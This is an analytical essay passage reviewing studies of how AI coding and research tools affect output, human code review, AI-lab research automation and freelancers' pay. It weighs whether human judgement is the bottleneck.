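In the first careful study, in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers work on open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, its estimates suggested a speed-up, but it considered them unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the programmers' mistaken belief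 is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out to double its output. In June 2025, its chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they each merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

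By the tenth month, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 produced before the target. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier output and with that of colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, then continued to rise with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is clearly distinguishable from zero. These methods may understate an effect that grows over time.

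The developers seem not to have split their changes into smaller ones, the easiest way to cheat on a target like this, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes increased by more than the total did. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. None of this shows that the extra code was valuable, as He and colleagues note. Spending on Claude Code, one of the tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

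The reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests in the whole company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company made up much of the difference with software:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
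| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 afterwards, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to 99, about ninefold. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before but covering a much smaller share of the total.

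Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI, contributors usually closed it without explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. The paper itself found no increase in rounds at its authors' company, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to merging.

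### Whether human judgement is the bottleneck

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write. Their figures show that attention was scarce, but it is less clear that judgement was, because the company worked around the shortage of attention without obvious problems. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

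Perhaps the AI reviewers supplied enough judgement, perhaps much of the old human review had never caught many faults, or perhaps the damage had not yet appeared. Code that works but nobody understands may cause no trouble until someone has to change it two years later, and a count of reversed changes would not show the problem until then. A firm could test this by having people carefully review a random sample of pull requests, leaving the rest to AI, and comparing the faults that customers found in each group over the following years.

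The results also varied with the age of the code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44 percent in code that the company began since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older code, an increase that could have been due to chance. A shortage of reviewers' judgement doesn't obviously explain this difference. Old programs contain many decisions that only the people who made them can explain, so an agent working on them may lack context more than judgement. The newer code also used more modern technology, which might be easier for AI to work with.

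Even when firms write and merge more code, customers may not get much more from it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose results MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. A shortage of good decisions may explain the 150-point gap, and the O-ring models would predict something similar if AI improved only the coding.

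Amdahl's law can produce the same gap, though. Suppose a team spends 36 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast at that part. The coding then takes about 13 hours and the other 64 hours are unchanged. The team needs 77 hours for what used to take 100, so it can release 30 percent more. The 64 hours could include deciding what to build, which takes judgement, but they could also include just waiting for an app store's approval.

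People don't install more apps just because programmers have written more. Even a team with perfect judgement could publish an excellent app and find that its intended users already had a similar one. To blame the gap on judgement, researchers would need to record what was holding up finished code. Judgement would be the bottleneck if most of the code was delayed until a manager decided whether customers wanted it, but if the main delay was running tests, a faster computer would help more than an agent with better judgement.

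### AI research at the AI companies

AI companies are unusually well placed to supply the traits their agents lack. They employ hundreds of people who can tell a promising experiment from a pointless one, and computers can score much of the work. They are also the main source of figures on how far AI has automated AI research.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both numbers are self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised the work that Claude led.

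OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This is also a company's assessment of its own product. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

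That result concerns only the successes, so the agents completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. But the number of interventions matters less than what each one involved. A researcher might glance at a plan and approve it within a minute, or she might notice that a token limit has ruined the experiment, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do in Epoch AI's trial. Both would count as one intervention, although the second supplies the judgement that the result depended on. A record of the researcher's time, and of what would have happened if she had done nothing, would be more informative.

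The 26 percent also doesn't measure speed. Even if it were a share of working time, and Claude did all of that work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead. It could also be smaller, because supervising Claude takes time and Claude may lead the less important projects. Since the programmers in METR's study misjudged even their own speed, a measurement by outsiders would be more reliable than either company's estimate.

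### What clients now pay for

If people supply a scarce trait that AI lacks, clients should be willing to pay for it. Freelance marketplaces are a good place to test this, because clients there buy work by the job and can easily try AI instead.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7 percent after ChatGPT appeared, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). A freelancer's education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. This looks like the opposite of a premium for human judgement, since a client who thinks any freelancer with a chatbot will produce much the same text may as well choose a cheap one. But ratings and degrees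 are only rough signs of judgement, so clients may still value it and look for it in other ways, such as a trial job.

Some freelancers are paid to supply what AI left out. In PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, a September survey, 36.6 percent of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish AI-produced work, and 28.7 percent said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Even when a job needs a person to finish it, that person can have little bargaining power if many others could do the same work.

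Upwork's own research is more encouraging for freelancers. Upwork (2026) reported in July that those who did AI work earned 34 percent more an hour than those who didn't. Earnings rose by 45 percent in a year for freelancers doing more complex work with AI, whereas earnings per contract fell by 13 percent in generative and creative production, even as the number of new contracts grew by 90 percent. Upwork attributes these differences within AI work to judgement, but complex work also requires specialist knowledge, and Upwork has a financial interest in persuading firms that they need people.

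A study that OpenAI and Upwork released jointly on 10 November 2026 makes a closer comparison. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* describes a shift in demand, with clients combining skills in new ways and setting larger budgets for projects that involve AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that, among postings in the same subcategory and month, AI-related fixed-price projects had budgets about 52 percent higher. For hourly work, clients offered rates only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers on AI-related contracts worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

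Clients were therefore buying more hours at nearly the same price per hour. This suggests that much of the 34 percent premium in Upwork's July report comes from AI being more common in well-paid fields, since the premium almost disappears within one kind of work. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the July figure is based on what freelancers earned and the November figures on what clients offered. The November figures are also only associations, and clients with ambitious projects may simply be more likely to mention AI.

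People could still be supplying the missing traits during the extra hours. A freelancer might have spent those hours working out what the client needed and correcting what the AI produced, or building a bigger product. Both look the same on an invoice, so telling them apart would require timesheets that recorded checking and building separately.
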